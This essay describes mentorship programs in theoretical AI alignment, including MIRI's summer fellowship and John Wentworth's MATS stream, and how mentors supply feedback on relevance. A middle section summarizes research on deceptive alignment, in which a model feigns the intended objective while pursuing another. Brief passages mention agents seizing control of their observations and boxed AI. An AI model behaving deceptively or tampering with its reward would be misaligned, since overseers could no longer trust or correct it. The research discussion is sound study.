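# Mentorship programs as a substitute for missing feedback in theoretical alignment research

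## Feedback in research and what a mentor can supply

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Most of its researchers do empirical work on existing AI models, studying the models' internal workings (interpretability) or testing how they behave (evaluations). A much smaller group does theory. Some of them work on agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals, beliefs and optimization are. These researchers hope the answers will help make advanced AI safe.

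Theoretical alignment research has few benchmarks and few clearly stated problems, so a newcomer can work for months without learning whether the work is any good. Since 2015, several programs have paired newcomers with experienced researchers, beginning with a summer fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Part of the idea is that a mentor's judgement can provide the feedback that experiments provide in other fields.

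### Correctness and relevance

A chemist who predicts that a reaction will work can run it. An engineer with a new way of training a model can try it on a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks, and often see within days whether the score went up. Mathematicians write proofs, which another mathematician or a proof-checking program can check line by line. Referees then read the paper, and over the following years other researchers either use the result or ignore it.

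Some feedback concerns correctness, meaning whether a proof, calculation or experiment is right, and some concerns relevance, meaning whether the result helps with the problem the researcher wanted to solve. Engineers often get both at once, since a device that fails its users is usually both wrong and useless. In theoretical work, researchers can get feedback on correctness without learning whether the result is relevant. Suppose a researcher proves that an idealized agent with a certain kind of goal will always let its operators switch it off. Readers can check every line of the proof without learning whether the theorem matters for a real AI system. For that, they would have to know whether its assumptions fit the system, for instance whether a trained network has anything like the goal in the theorem.

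Theorems in pure mathematics don't have to describe anything outside mathematics, but those in agent foundations do. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes the work as an attempt to understand a real phenomenon, agents, by almost entirely mathematical methods. Altair reads mathematics books, paces while thinking, tries to prove theorems, and reports never having felt the need for an experiment. The closest substitutes for experiments are searching the literature and talking to other researchers to see whether an idea is sane. So even an established researcher in this field gets much of the available feedback from colleagues.

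### Three problems without a test

MIRI released its agenda for the field in December 2014, with *Our new technical research agenda overview*, and retitled it in 2016 to include the words "agent foundations". Many of the agenda's problems concern what MIRI's researchers later called embedded agency. Standard theories of rational choice treat an agent like someone playing a video game, who stands outside the game, presses buttons and watches the screen. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and has to reason about itself.

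In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the five-and-ten problem to show how quickly this causes trouble. A program whose only goal is money must take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It has access to its own source code and to that of its very simple world. It decides by searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, it takes the five, though one would expect it to take the ten.

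The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a formal system can prove that "P is provable" implies P, then it can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that":

□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be the sentence "if the program takes the five it gets five dollars, and if it takes the ten it gets nothing". Suppose P has a proof. The program will find the proof and take the five, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false, and the program does not take the ten. So if P is provable, P is true. The program can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem P is provable, and the program takes the five because of that proof.

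A logician can confirm all of this in an afternoon. It is much harder to say whether the problem matters for AI, since hardly anyone expects to build an advanced system that chooses its actions by searching for proofs about itself. Demski and Garrabrant offer some evidence that the problem is not limited to proof search. An agent that is only 95% sure of its situation can still make the same reasoning error within that 95%. Forcing the agent to try each action at random now and then helps in many cases, but it teaches the agent what happens when it acts unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when it acts that way as a rule. In their example, an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, while a policy of stealing would cost the applicant the job. The puzzle persists through these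 changes, which is a reason to take it seriously, though the changes are all to models on paper. Demski and Garrabrant say that in most cases they do not directly link a research problem to a particular failure of an AI system. They claim that today's basic concepts of agency are wrong, and that future developers would be in a bad position if they still relied on them.

The problem of naturalized induction does not include a test for proposed solutions. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that sees one bit of data at a time and predicts the next. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains that in this setting the possible worlds are all the computable ones, simpler worlds get more weight, and the learner is scored on how well it predicts. None of these three specifications still holds when the learner is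 part of the world it is learning about. Only worlds that contain the learner are then possible, and nobody knows how to describe that set or how to weight it. The problem statement also includes the question "How is the agent scored?" A researcher who takes it up therefore has to invent the scoring rule as part of the solution, and has no other rule for judging whether the invented one is good.

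Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a scoring rule for agents in 2007, based on how much reward an agent collects across all computable environments. Soares and Fallenstein call it the type of formalization they are looking for but reject it as incomplete, because an agent that scored very well would probably have found a way to seize control of its own observations. Their objection is that the definition, though consistent, measures the wrong thing.

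Theoretical alignment research does get feedback on correctness, though sometimes late. The best-known model of an ideal agent is Hutter's AIXI, which considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the existing guarantees about its actions assume "realizability", meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, which an agent smaller than its world cannot count on. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) later set out to state precisely the failures commonly attributed to AIXI as an embedded agent, and to prove that they occur in a variant of the model. Readers can now check claims that had circulated informally. Researchers still disagree about how much the failures of an uncomputable ideal reveal about a neural network.

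Logical uncertainty, the third problem, is about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that one has neither proved nor refuted. Someone may know exactly how a complicated machine of chutes and levers works and still be unsure where a ball will come out, because working it through takes too long. Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Mathematics can rule out some answers. One group had defined a desirable way of setting the initial probabilities, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computer program could even approximate it. However, Soares and Fallenstein write that it is not yet clear which properties one should want from such probabilities. They concede that work on the agenda as a whole, begun so early, may turn out to be irrelevant.

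### Deconfusion and research taste

In 2016 MIRI researchers published a theory of logical uncertainty called logical induction, which MIRI counted among its main successes. Nate Soares explained why in MIRI's *2018 update* (2018), which he wrote with other staff. He describes MIRI's aim as "deconfusion", which means turning a vague puzzle into concepts clear enough to state a definite problem, so that one can "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused by questions about infinity that a student can now handle, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts and passed them on. Logical induction counted as progress because a few years earlier nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and logical induction gave them one.

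This is a reasonable standard, but an outsider will find it hard to apply. Soares admits that for now people must recognize deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Peer review helps little, since Soares knew of no AI venue that would accept a paper whose message is that its authors used to be confused about something and are now less so. One reason is that a clarified idea tends to sound obvious once someone has stated it. Use by others also helps little, since machine learning researchers had no practical use for logical induction and MIRI never expected them to. In the same post, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private by default, and it listed less feedback from outside researchers among the drawbacks.

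That leaves research taste, the skill of judging in advance which problems and approaches will prove worthwhile. Soares writes that MIRI's agenda had required new hires to be an extremely close fit on research taste, and that MIRI could relax this requirement somewhat for its newer, software-based projects, where researchers could learn more from the work itself about what to do next.

Research taste is slow to learn even in experimental work, where months can pass before a researcher finds out whether an idea was good. As a shortcut, Chris Olah suggests in *Research Taste Exercises* that researchers write down a list of ideas and have a respected mentor rate each one. Olah grants that this feedback is generally worse than the feedback from carrying out an idea, but a researcher can get orders of magnitude more of it.

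### Four things a mentor can supply

The simplest thing a mentor can supply is a problem to work on. A newcomer to machine learning can pick a benchmark and try to beat it, but a newcomer to agent foundations may spend an entire short program looking for a question precise enough to attack. Soares calls precisely naming a problem half the battle, so a mentor who supplies one saves the fellow a great deal of work. The fellow also relies on the mentor's judgment that the problem is worth solving, usually without being able to assess it.

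Mentors also check for errors, such as a gap in a proof or a definition that fails on an easy example. This is valuable but fairly easy to get elsewhere, because another fellow or any good mathematician with some patience can do most of it.

A mentor's judgment of relevance is harder to replace. The mentor may tell the fellow that a correct result doesn't matter, or that a side remark in the draft matters more than the main theorem. In *My Research Process*, Neel Nanda (2025) says that the difference between a failed project and a great one is often skill at prioritizing, and that improving prioritization is one of the key ways a mentor like Nanda adds value. But Nanda and Olah both work in interpretability, where researchers carry out ideas on real models and find out fairly often that they were wrong, so a mentor has a record to learn from. Olah's exercise depends on that record, since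 the rating is a quick substitute for carrying the idea out. In agent foundations, a researcher can develop an idea into a proven theorem and still not know whether the idea was good.

Fellows also pick up habits of thought, good and bad, by working alongside a mentor. They learn how to build a toy example, when to abandon a definition, and which kinds of vagueness to worry about. Some of this may be impossible to write down. Soares draws a comparison with Michael Faraday, who could convey an intuition about electromagnetism only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, until James Clerk Maxwell found the equations. If agent foundations is still at Faraday's stage, a fellow may learn more from a month in the same room as a mentor than from the published papers.

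### When expert judgement is reliable

Daniel Kahneman's research showed that expert intuition is often wrong, while Gary Klein's showed how good it can be, mainly in people such as fire commanders. They spent several years trying to locate their disagreement and found less of it than they expected. Their joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), concludes that skilled intuition needs two things. The environment must be regular enough that the cues available to the expert reliably predict later outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. Forecasters of long-term political events do not, and in Philip Tetlock's research they did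 no better than untrained newspaper readers. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a clear consensus among researchers since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under specifiable conditions.

Expertise can also be patchy. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard figures such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. A mentor in agent foundations probably has expertise of this kind. Kahneman and Klein cite a list of professions with real expertise that includes mathematicians, and a mentor who has spent years having proofs confirmed or refuted should be good at finding errors. The same mentor may be less reliable at judging relevance, because a researcher who decided in 2015 that a certain theorem would matter for advanced AI has since had little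 rapid or unequivocal feedback on that decision.

A mentor with poor judgment might not notice it, either. Kahneman and Klein find that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because it often reflects how coherent a person's information is, and a researcher with a tidy picture of the alignment problem will have very coherent information. Reputation is not a much better guide. Klein's school usually identifies experts by the opinion of their peers, but it also asks for evidence that this opinion tracks objective success, which researchers in agent foundations have trouble providing.

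Worse, feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein, following the psychologist Robin Hogarth, call environments where this happens "wicked". An early twentieth-century physician accurately predicted which patients on the ward would develop typhoid, but only because he gave them the disease by examining their tongues with unwashed hands to confirm his hunches. A mentor who selects fellows for shared taste, and later takes their agreement as a sign of being right, could be making a similar mistake.

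These findings are about intuition, however, and a good mentor gives reasons. A fellow can examine an argument such as "Drop this, because your theorem assumes that the agent knows its own source code" without trusting the mentor's instincts. Mentors also get partial feedback when someone shows that an attractive idea cannot work, as happened with the proposal on logical probabilities.

How far that can go depends on whether theorists of agency need experiments, which is disputed. Altair holds that researchers already have the information they need about agents and lack only an understanding of it. His example is Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation by thinking and did not need experiments to get past the obstacles. A commenter on Altair's post, a self-described outsider to AI safety, replies that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a clean formal theory,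 and that theorists of agency could test their ideas on humans and existing AI models but don't. Another commenter lists more successes of pure thought, including Einstein's, and the first replies that those theories were accepted only after scientists had checked them against experiments.

If Altair is right, a mentor can learn to judge relevance well, roughly as mathematicians learn to judge conjectures, by thinking hard and letting colleagues find the mistakes. If the critic is right, an experienced mentor has had years of practice with very little feedback, and the mentor's opinion on whether a result matters has been tested hardly more than the fellow's own.

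## The MIRI Summer Fellows Program, 2015 to 2019

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program was MIRI's first large effort to train newcomers in its kind of research. MIRI held the retreat every summer from 2015 to 2019 with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that gives workshops on reasoning and decision-making. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) states that the program aimed to help computer scientists and mathematicians contribute effectively to alignment research. MIRI had released its agenda only months earlier and began 2015 with three researchers, so a newcomer with an idea about logical uncertainty could ask very few people whether it was any good. The program let newcomers work in person with some of those people for a few weeks each summer.

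### What the fellows did there

The first program ran from 7 to 26 July 2015. Anna Salamon of CFAR announced it about ten weeks before it started, according to Issa Rice and Vipul Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. The 2016 program lasted 16 days and had 14 participants, including undergraduates, startup founders and assistant professors. In 2018 the organizers called it the AI Summer Fellows Program, extended it to 18 days and planned for 20 to 24 people. The last program ran from 9 to 24 August 2019 at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, California. It was free for fellows. In both 2018 and 2019, the selection process included an interview for finalists.

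MIRI and CFAR named four skills that they hoped to improve. In the 2018 announcement, *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, these were:

- CFAR's own techniques of applied rationality, from its introductory and alumni workshops
- clear thinking about the foundations of AI and other philosophically confusing subjects
- forecasting how AI will develop and what different attempts to align it would achieve
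- technical alignment research, with attention to one's own habits of thought and crash courses in logical uncertainty, decision theory and reflection (how a reasoner can reason about itself)

Only the last of these is research training in the usual sense. The organizers reworded the list for 2019. The second skill now explicitly included deconfusion, the third became knowing where leading researchers disagree and why, and the fourth became "generative research skill". The announcement, *MIRI Summer Fellows Program*, describes this fourth skill partly as being able to "locate a good question, sniff out promising threads". That is very close to research taste, and two weeks is a short time to learn it.

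Research took up a small part of the schedule. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) lists a four-day CFAR retreat, a two-day course on MIRI's agenda, three days of working together on research topics, and three days of other activities, with rest days in between. The other activities included forecasting practice, planning future collaborations and one-on-one conversations with MIRI researchers, which gave each fellow some hours of individual attention. MIRI described the program's main purpose as building problem-solving skills and mathematical intuitions, along with an immersive crash course in its active projects. In the 2019 announcement, MIRI promised "multiple days" of hands-on research with its staff but didn't say how many.

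### A place to find researchers

MIRI also used the program to find people to hire. This worked well at first, though it is unclear how much the program itself contributed. MIRI's *September 2015 newsletter* (2015) credits a successful fundraiser and a series of summer workshops for the decision to hire two mathematicians, Mihály Bárász and Scott Garrabrant. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) credits the workshops and the fellows program together for the same two job offers. The 2016 recap counts one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 fellows program. Even that is a lot from one summer for an organization that ended 2015 with six full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had doubts about CFAR's management and saw only limited improvement over two years. It named the 2015 program as a possible exception because it understood that the program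 had recruited fairly well for MIRI.

The program remained one of the main ways into the field. In 2018 MIRI wrote that it generally hired agent foundations researchers from among people it had come to know through online forums, local groups, visits and events like this one. That makes sense given how closely MIRI wanted new researchers to match its own research taste. An interviewer can test someone's mathematics in an hour, but it is easier to judge which questions they pick and when they give up on an idea after watching them work for two weeks.

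MIRI and CFAR ran a separate workshop for programmers, AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), which they first held in February 2018 and repeated seven times that year. The workshops lasted five days and took place about every two months. They leaned more toward computer science than the fellows program, which was more mathematical and meant for people interested in embedded agency. MIRI (2019) reported eight workshops in 2019 and plans for ten in 2020, and said they had led to "a good number of new hires" at MIRI and elsewhere. CFAR wrote in a progress report that 12 AIRCS graduates had gone on to jobs or internships in technical safety research, and that it thought the workshop had played a real causal part in 9 of those cases. It also listed as a benefit that MIRI got to know its candidates better.

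Being taught and assessed by the same people can be uncomfortable. In *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, Arthur describes attending a workshop while MIRI was considering him for an internship. One exercise, called circling, involved talking openly about one's feelings, which he found extremely awkward in front of a possible employer. Half a week after the workshop, the recruiter told him that MIRI would not go ahead for now. In a public reply to the post, the recruiter agreed that the workshop had settled the question, and said their best guess beforehand had been that Arthur did not yet know enough about AI safety to fit in at MIRI straight away. Arthur answered that this would have been useful to hear earlier, and that he didn't remember anyone telling him.

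This is one person's account of a workshop he says he appreciated overall, and the recruiter disputes some of it. But the fellows program also combined teaching with recruiting, which can get in the way of feedback. A fellow who hopes for a job has a reason to hide confusion from the researchers best able to clear it up, and the researchers may form a useful opinion of the fellow but share it only with each other.

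### Two days of blog posts

The best public record of what fellows produced comes from two writing days. On the fourteenth day of both the 2018 and 2019 programs, the organizers gave all attendees the whole day to write up ideas for the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) lists 28 posts from 10 July 2018. The forum opened in beta that day (EA Forum, *AI Alignment Forum*), so the fellows were among its first users. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) lists 32 posts from 22 August 2019, not counting an announcement. Four are by MIRI staff and one is a question from Pace and the researcher Carl Shulman, which leaves 27.

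Most of the titles suggest a conceptual argument. A fair number suggest a definition or a model, and only a few suggest a mathematical result, as one would expect from a single day's writing. Titles about strategy (how AI development might play out and who would gain from it) appear only in 2019.

| Kind of post | 10 July 2018 | 22 August 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical result | "Bounding Goodhart's Law" | "Markets are Universal for Logical Induction" |
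| Definition or model | "A universal score for optimizers" | "Computational Model: Causal Diagrams with Symmetry" |
| Conceptual argument | "Conceptual problems with utility functions" | "Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility" |
| Strategy | none | "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage" |

Publishing gave the fellows an audience beyond the retreat, but readers often commented little. Sixteen of the 28 posts from 2018 drew five comments or fewer, even counting those added over the following seven years. The two with the most comments were by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who were already MIRI researchers. The 27 posts from 2019 did a little better, with a median of seven comments.

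The response to John Wentworth's "Markets are Universal for Logical Induction" is a good example of the feedback a theorist could expect. Logical induction sets the probabilities of unproven mathematical statements like prices in a market where simple programs place bets. In his title, Wentworth makes the converse claim, that any method meeting the theory's standard can be described as such a market. The post was one of the best-liked of the day, with a score of 77 from readers' votes, and MIRI picked it as a highlight in its newsletter. It received two comments in six years. "Bounding Goodhart's Law", from 2018, received 43 points and two comments. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.) An author could learn from a score of 77 that readers were impressed, but not whether anyone had checked the proof or had a use for the result.

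Mathematical posts sometimes drew discussion. One on utility functions that allow some goods to outweigh any amount of others scored only 19 but drew 29 comments, perhaps because it addressed a familiar puzzle about whether one person's torture could be worse than a vast number of dust specks in people's eyes. The fellows' most discussed posts were two by Daniel Kokotajlo. One, with 47 comments, argued that a leading AI project could gain a decisive advantage even if progress is gradual. The other, with 56, was about agents that rush to make binding commitments before their rivals do. Anyone who follows AI can have an opinion on these subjects, but few people can say anything helpful about a theorem on logical induction.

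Evan Hubinger's "Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility" fell in between, with 47 points and 26 comments. An AI system is corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down. MIRI had worked on this in 2015, made less progress than it expected, and wondered in its review of that year whether the problem was harder than it had thought. Hubinger approached it through machine learning, asking what would have to happen inside a trained model for it to be corrigible. He worked on closely related questions for years afterwards. Wentworth also stayed in the field and later became a mentor. But both had experience beyond the writing day, and Hubinger in particular had finished a major paper before the 2019 program.

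### A paper that began in 2018

That paper is the program's best-known product. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, examines what happens when training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, meaning it searches possible plans or outputs for those that do best by some objective of its own. Developers choose the training objective, but they don't directly choose the objective the model ends up with.

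In the paper's example, developers train a system to find the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. The system might learn to go to doors or to go to red things, and both lead to the same behavior and the same reward during training. If it has learned to go to red things and is then put in a maze with a blue door and some red objects, it will navigate skillfully to the wrong place. The paper calls the task of closing the gap between the intended objective and the learned one the inner alignment problem. It also describes a worse case, deceptive alignment, in which a capable model behaves as though it had the intended objective while having another.

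Hubinger described the paper's origin in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment* (2020). While a programming intern at MIRI, Hubinger went to the summer fellows program and heard people there talk about "optimization daemons", an earlier name for roughly this worry. A few of the fellows decided to look into it, and that led to the paper. Hubinger does not mention the year, but it must have been 2018. Three of the four main authors (Hubinger, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse) and the fifth author, Garrabrant, posted on the writing day of 10 July 2018, and the paper was published before the 2019 program began.

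The posts from the writing day gave little sign of what followed. Hubinger wrote about type theory and Skalse about agents that share source code. The post whose title came closest to the paper's subject, "Conditions under which misaligned subagents can (not) arise in classifiers", was by a pseudonymous author and got 12 points and two comments. Yet "inner alignment" became a standard term, and researchers were still linking to the paper's introduction in new posts in December 2025.

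The program did give the fellows two things they needed for the paper, a problem that more experienced people already took seriously but had not yet stated clearly, and collaborators who wanted to work on it. The fellows also brought some independence from MIRI's views. Hubinger started from the assumption that advanced AI would probably resemble today's machine learning, only larger, and that researchers should try to align systems of that kind. Many people at MIRI thought such systems very unlikely to be aligned and were looking for a different approach. As a result, the program's most influential work was theory about neural networks, some distance from the embedded agency problems it mainly taught.

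Most of the detailed feedback seems to have come later. The authors took most of a year to finish, and they thank 14 people by name for comments on earlier versions, including Demski; Linda Linsefors, who had taken part in the same writing day; and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI. Christiano later invited Hubinger to apply for an internship there. By 2024 Hubinger was leading a team at the AI company Anthropic, according to AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024).

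### What a few weeks of feedback can do

A short retreat is a good place to find out that an idea is wrong, if the idea is precise enough. At MIRI's first workshop of 2015, a similar but shorter event, Garrabrant proposed a conjecture linking the lengths of proofs to counterfactuals, here meaning what would follow if a program did something it does not do. After some revision there were two versions, and the mathematician Sam Eisenstat showed that both were false. A newcomer working alone might have spent months on either one. Refuting them took someone with the right background who cared about the question, and such people met at events like these.

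Much of the time, fellows did not yet have a conjecture. After three days of joint research, a fellow might have a question and the beginnings of a definition. A MIRI researcher could say whether the question was new, whether someone had already tried the obvious approach, and whether it seemed worth pursuing. Such feedback on relevance is valuable before a person spends a year on something. But the researcher was judging a plan, not a result, and the fellow had no time to carry out the plan and find out whether the advice had been good. Neither the 2018 nor the 2019 announcement promised a mentor after the last day.

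After the program, fellows' access to feedback varied. The few whom MIRI hired could keep getting its researchers' opinions every week. *Risks from Learned Optimization* had several co-authors, who could give one another feedback and eventually had a draft good enough that busy people would read it. A fellow who went home with a half-formed idea and a blog post with three comments was in roughly the same position as before the program, but understood the field better and had some people to write to.

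A job offer was also feedback, probably the clearest that MIRI gave. It showed that experienced researchers found a fellow promising. But they were judging the person, and a fellow who got no offer could not easily tell whether the reason was their ideas, their background or just the small number of posts.

### Why it stopped

At the end of 2019, MIRI expected to continue the program. In February of that year, Open Philanthropy had recommended a two-year grant of $2,652,500, and the planned uses included a summer fellows program. MIRI (2019) wrote in its fundraising post that it was considering a shorter format.

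Then the pandemic ended residential events. CFAR was already in a weaker position, since Open Philanthropy had given it an exit grant in February 2020, enough for roughly one more year of operation. In June it announced a sabbatical. Hubinger said in the 2020 interview that the fellows program was not happening because of the pandemic and would hopefully return soon, but it did not return. MIRI meanwhile discontinued the research programs it had been recruiting for through the AIRCS workshops, so there was much less reason to revive the workshops when people could travel again.

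Hiring had stalled as well. *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* describes an application for an engineering post in late February 2020 by someone who hoped to become a researcher eventually. MIRI promised to get in touch once the pandemic no longer prevented hiring, but never did.

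## John Wentworth's stream at MATS, 2022 to 2023

By the end of 2021, MIRI's summer program had not run for two years. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) had started a six-week trial of a new program for newcomers, ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS), with Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI summer fellow, as the only mentor. According to the organizers' account, *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, each fellow spent the last stage writing an explainer that also expanded on a piece of existing research Hubinger had picked. Hubinger judged the explainers to decide who would go on to do new research with a mentor. This was a sensible first test because a mentor can compare an explainer with the original research but has nothing similar to compare a new idea with.

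The second round of MATS, in summer 2022, had six mentors, including John Wentworth. Each mentor led a stream, a group of fellows working on that mentor's research agenda, and wrote its selection questions. Fellows read for about ten hours a week for four weeks, tried out the work in a two-week "research sprint" and, if that went well, spent eight weeks in Berkeley. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* argues that working one-to-one with a mentor is the best and quickest way to learn to do alignment theory. The organizers considered mentors' time the scarcest resource, so they would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

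MATS still has theory streams, but most of the program is now about other subjects. It was called ML Alignment Theory Scholars when Open Philanthropy recommended $1,538,000 for the third cohort. The organizers later added an ampersand, making it ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. The letters now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security, according to the Alignment Forum's entry on *SERI MATS*. The program now runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley and London, and theory comes near the end of its list of subjects that alumni work on, after interpretability, evaluations and governance.

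Wentworth's stream stayed close to the original purpose. His agenda, *The Plan*, starts with sorting out "our fundamental confusions about agency" before building an AI that learns human values. In a 2022 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he discussed agency in bacteria and financial markets. He also discussed natural abstractions, which are concepts that many different kinds of mind would supposedly arrive at because they summarize the world well.

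### Six weeks of exercises

In December 2022, Rohan, a fellow in the third cohort, published *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, a day-by-day account of the program. The fellows met online four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour. In many of the workshops, they could quickly find out that they were wrong, which is rare in theoretical work.

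In the first week, Wentworth put a curved toy-car track on a table. Groups of two or three had to work out where to place a cup on the floor to catch a metal ball released from the top of the track. They could ask for measurements, and they aimed to succeed on the first try. A simple calculation can easily fail. Suppose the ball descends 30 cm in height on the track, leaves it horizontally and falls another 75 cm to the floor. If it slid without friction, it would land 2√(0.30 × 0.75) meters from the end of the track, or about 95 cm. But when a solid ball rolls, two sevenths of its energy goes into spin, so it lands at about 80 cm. A group that forgot the spin would miss by 15 cm and know within a second that its model lacked something.

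Wentworth had used a similar exercise with his summer fellows, who estimated how long a program would take to run and then ran it (*MATS Models*, 2022).

Experiments on neural networks were harder. In the second week, fellows trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and tried to compute the eigenvalues of its Hessian, which measure how sharply the network's error curves upward in different directions around the trained weights. The background reading included work that another MATS fellow had done under Hubinger. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* argues that a network that discards information distinguishing its training inputs tends to end up in a flat region, where many changes to the weights make no difference. Its use for teaching in a second stream is a small sign of its relevance. Rohan and some others did not get far with the computation, or with interpreting their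 measurements two days later. He took this as a warning that he might need to get better at experiments, and also concluded that he preferred theory and writing for now.

In the alignment game tree, one fellow listed as many proposals for aligning AI as possible in a shared document, the others wrote under each one how it would fail, the first fellow revised the proposals to address those failures, and the cycle repeated. In the fifth week they played again and looked for the failures that kept coming up, which Wentworth considers the core problems. He thinks most newcomers waste years on dead ends and hopes the game will shorten that time. As evidence, he notes that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano all arrived by different routes at ontology identification, the problem of translating between an AI's concepts and human ones. He adds that Christiano got there within months of adopting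 a similar method. However, this is a small sample from one small field, and Wentworth chose researchers who agree.

Rohan found that playing the game quickly required knowing many proposals and their weaknesses by heart, and suggested looking them up while playing. When about 15 fellows built a single tree in summer 2022, many complained that it was unmanageable.

In another workshop, participants looked for existing evidence about alignment proposals by finding real-world analogies. One proposal, AI safety via debate, has AIs argue against each other before a human judge. Its closest analogy may be a jury trial, and Wentworth counts the unreliability of juries against it. Rohan was inclined to agree but wanted to hear the best case for debate first. He also found that the exercise gave little insight into the proposals that had no good analogy.

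In writing week, each fellow drafted an explainer on a piece of mathematics slightly beyond their grasp. A partner read the draft and described the picture or example that came to mind, and the author compared it with the intended one. Rohan found things he had not explained properly. A mismatch probably means the text is unclear, but the text can still be wrong when the pictures match, so the exercise mainly gives feedback on the writing. Rohan did not finish his explainer, which was about the transformer architecture used in language models.

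In the last week, fellows went up on a virtual stage and Wentworth gave his opinion of their research plans. Of all the exercises, this came closest to telling newcomers whether their research was relevant, which is the feedback they find hardest to get elsewhere. But Rohan thought most of the value came from interesting remarks of a kind he could also find in Wentworth's posts. He also thought a more concrete plan would have drawn more useful comments, but he had struggled to make one because he did not know how to divide his time between learning and research.

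Another participant replied that they had struggled with the same exercises. Wentworth agreed that many of the exercises needed more time, but named only one that he had run badly.

### A definition without a claim

The conjecture workshop came at the end of theory week. In the version described in *MATS Models*, fellows work in pairs. One has an intuitive argument, and the other keeps asking for concrete examples without adding ideas or judging whether the argument is right. In Wentworth's example, someone planning a party wants ten people in one room on one night, so the invitations must all give the same time and place. More generally, a system that steers part of the world into a narrow set of outcomes needs its actions to "point in the same direction". The pair then tries to express the argument mathematically. Finally, they "wiggle" an example, varying whatever the formula leaves free,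 to see whether the formula allows things that the original idea does not.

The fellows had spent the first day of theory week defining boundaries, such as the one between an organism and its surroundings. The researcher Andrew Critch had proposed boundaries as a missing concept in utility theory. Rohan enjoyed this and came up with interesting ideas. But when he had to make a conjecture three days later, he couldn't quickly think of a suitable one and used a statement that "didn't really make sense". According to Wentworth, a conjecture usually needs one set of properties to assume and another to derive from them. Many fellows had turned an intuitive concept into a formal definition and stopped there, so they had no claim to prove or refute.

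A small example makes the missing step clear. Let X be the state of everything inside a cell, Z the state of everything outside it, and B the state of its membrane. A fellow might call B a boundary if X and Z are independent given B:

P(x, z | b) = P(x | b) · P(z | b)

In words, anyone who knows the state of the membrane learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. This is a definition, so there is nothing yet to prove. For a conjecture, the fellow has to add a consequence, for instance:

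I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;B)

Here I(X;Z) is the mutual information of X and Z, the number of bits that observing one reveals on average about the other. The claim is that the inside shares no more information with the outside than it shares with the boundary. It is a case of the data processing inequality, a standard result, and the proof is short. One can split the information that B and Z together give about X in two ways:

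I(X;B) + I(X;Z|B) = I(X;Z) + I(X;B|Z)

By the definition, I(X;Z|B) is zero, and I(X;B|Z) cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot be larger than I(X;B). If the membrane had only eight possible states, the inside and the outside could share at most three bits of information.

Any reader who knows some information theory can check that this is correct. Stating a claim also makes the definition's flaws easier to see. Suppose B is the whole outside world, so that B equals Z. B still meets the definition, because someone who already knows Z learns nothing more from it, but the inequality reduces to I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Z). A better definition would have to rule out boundaries like this one.

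The proof doesn't settle whether the theorem is relevant to alignment. The fellows had also discussed what their definitions implied for "boxed" AI, which interacts with the world only through specific channels. If B is the state of those channels, the theorem limits how many bits the AI and the outside world can share, but it doesn't limit the harm, since one bit is enough to set off a bomb. It also assumes that the AI has no other channel, which someone would have to check on the actual machine. Wentworth had asked the fellows what would go wrong if people relied heavily on their definitions, and he was looking for objections like these. None of the fellows thought they had found the "True Name" of boundaries, meaning a formalization that holds up however hard a powerful optimizer pushes against it.

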